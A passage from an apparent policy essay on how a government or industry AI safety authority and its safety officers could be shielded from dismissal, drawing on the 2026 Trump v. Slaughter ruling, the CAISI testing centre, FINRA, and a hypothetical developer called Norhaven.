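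Reyes postponed ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. As of late July 2026, the docket showed no appeal, and both sides were preparing to ask her for a final judgment.

A 30-day notice period could matter a great deal to an AI authority, even if it may matter little to an inspector with years left to serve. Norhaven's safety officer found the failed test a week before launch. If the authority's director could stay in post for 30 days after a notice of dismissal, the director could support the officer until the decision was made. The law would have to forbid the government from putting the director on leave during that time, which Reyes thought could happen to the inspectors if she reinstated them. It would also need a stronger penalty than the inspectors' law, such as voiding any dismissal made without notice.

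### What the Supreme Court decided

The related case concerned the FTC, whose leaders had much stronger protection from removal. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats anyway, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on a 1935 precedent.

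The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president and that officials who use it act on his behalf, so he must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. An AI authority that could fine developers or block their releases would very probably use it too, and the president could then dismiss its director for any reason.

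Roberts also argued that voters can judge a president only if he is responsible for what his officials do, so that when they use power badly, people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". This resembles the argument that one body is easier to watch, and it has some force here. If the developers captured the authority's director, a president could quickly replace that person, but a director with a protected term might serve the companies' interests for years. However, voters choose a president every four years on many issues, and few would change their vote because of a weak test for AI models.

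Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had settled one of the country's oldest debates "for all time", according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. She also criticised the exception the Court seemed to leave for the Federal Reserve. The same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in post while her lawsuit continued. The Federal Reserve has a long history of independence that a new AI authority would lack.

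The ruling leaves more room for an authority that cannot give orders to companies. The Court noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and mentioned powers to investigate and inform. Congress could put an AI authority in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. Such an authority could test models and publish the results, but it could not stop a release. Under current law, a federal authority can probably have either a veto over releases or a director protected from removal by the president, but not both.

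### The officers below the director

The safety officers may be better protected from removal than their director. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials. A federal judge in New York ruled in October 2026 that it can.

The case concerned Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of James Comey, a former FBI director and critic of the president. The Justice Department dismissed her by email in July 2025 without giving a reason. Furman (2026) explains in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that such prosecutors can legally be removed only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to respond. The department admitted that her performance reviews had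 been "outstanding" since 2019, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

Judge Jesse Furman reinstated her retroactively and ordered back pay. But he ruled 15 months after her dismissal, and the pay covers only the five months before she took another job. Lucas (2026) reports in *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI director Comey* that the department plans to appeal. A similar ruling would come far too late to stop Norhaven's release, although the prospect of one might make a government hesitate before dismissing a safety officer. Such a ruling also would not stop a compliant director from giving a protected officer easier tests to run.

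### The government's testing centre

The case of CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, suggests that a government can quickly weaken such a body without a court case. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been CAISI's acting director.

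In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarised an October news report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), cited two unnamed former officials who said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did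 not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because the centre no longer publishes its assessments. This seriously weakens the claim that one public body is easy to watch. Reporters found out about the dismissal, the deleted web page and the new reporting line, but they have not been able to find out whether the tests are still honest.

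There is also a reasonable case for bringing the centre closer to the president. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the planned move. Others told the Associated Press that the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

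The centre's distance from the president has not given it much influence. According to Transformer, it played only a marginal role when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff apparently tested it a few days before it went offline. But advisers and business leaders with access to the president seem to have had far more effect on the decision.

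Britain's institute has combined access with public results. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents about their models list several weaknesses that the institute found but none found by the American centre. Closeness to a head of government is therefore not a problem in itself, provided outsiders can still see the findings.

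However, an authority that appoints safety officers would need more distance from the president than a testing centre does. A testing centre succeeds if the president listens to its advice, but an appointing authority must sometimes support an officer who is delaying a launch that the president wants.

### If the industry ran it

A private authority, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would be harder for a president to control, but its members would probably pay for it and choose its first board. FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, is an example of an industry doing this with some safeguards.

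FINRA gets most of its money from fees on its member firms. A firm cannot easily avoid the fees by leaving, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it, although the firms elect some of the insiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

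FINRA regularly bars brokers from the industry, so a body that companies pay for can still punish people who work for them. But it has also missed very large frauds, including those of Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff, who each cheated investors out of billions of dollars. A committee of its board examined these failures in 2009. At least five sources had given FINRA's predecessor credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005, and its examiners had come across facts about Madoff's firm that, in hindsight, they should have pursued.

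Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor then owned. The regulator may have been too close to him, but there is no proof that his connections protected him. The SEC, a government agency, also missed both frauds, so FINRA's record is weak evidence that private regulators are worse than public ones. It is better evidence that a regulator with a majority of outside governors and a federal supervisor can still fail to follow up a warning.

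An AI body would also depend more on its members than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend any one of them without worrying about its budget. An AI body with five equal members would lose a fifth of its budget if one left after an unwelcome finding.

If a law made membership compulsory, the courts would probably expect a federal agency to supervise the body, and since *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss that agency's heads at will. But he would still have to influence the private body through the agency's formal decisions, which would take longer than sending an email and which companies and officers could challenge in court.

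### Protecting the authority

The table compares six ways to protect a central authority.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Replacing a whole board at once | The president can dismiss members in mid-term, as he did at the FTC |
| Selection by several bodies | Filling the authority with one person's allies | A government can leave the post vacant and use an acting director |
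| Funding by levy | Cutting the budget after an unwelcome finding | A hostile director can refuse to collect or spend the money |
| Published reasons for removal | Dismissing someone quietly | The government may give no reasons, as with the inspectors general |
| Reinstatement by a court | Removing someone illegally | The ruling may come after the official has found another job |
| More than one appointing body | Weakening every safety officer at once | Releases take longer, and each body can blame the other |

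Levies seem especially attractive because they keep both the developers and Congress out of the annual argument about money, but independent funding protects an authority only while its director is willing to use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, declined to take the next instalment.

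Staggered terms and selection by several bodies protect a board better outside the federal executive. Developers, scientific academies and state attorneys general could each choose part of a private authority's board, and no president could dismiss it. For a federal authority, the Congressional Research Service suggests other methods that *Slaughter* appears to allow. Congress could require Senate consent to each appointment, a quorum for any decision, or a supermajority vote. If the board had to include members of both parties, a supermajority rule would prevent the president's party from weakening a safety test by itself.

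A president who can dismiss board members can also leave too few of them to make decisions. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

How much damage this would do at an AI authority depends on what happens when the board cannot act. If developers may release a model unless the authority objects, an empty board means no oversight. If every release needs a safety officer's signature, and the officers lose their power to sign when the board is empty, releases stop. Developers would then lobby the president to fill the board quickly. The second rule protects the authority better, but it also lets a president stop releases across the industry by dismissing a few board members.

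Having more than one appointing body is the best protection against the failure of any one of them. Suppose a federal authority and a body set up by California each place an officer at every developer, and a release needs both officers' signatures. If each body has a 10% chance of losing its independence in a given year, and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1%. Political pressure on one might well reach the other, which would make the true figure higher. Congress could also override the California law that set up the second body.

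At Norhaven, the federal officer applies the new director's 10% limit and signs. The Californian officer keeps to the 1% limit and refuses to sign. The chief executive tells reporters that Washington considers her model safe and that a state official is costing the company $300 million. Each authority publishes its test results, so the hospitals can see that both officers measured 6%.
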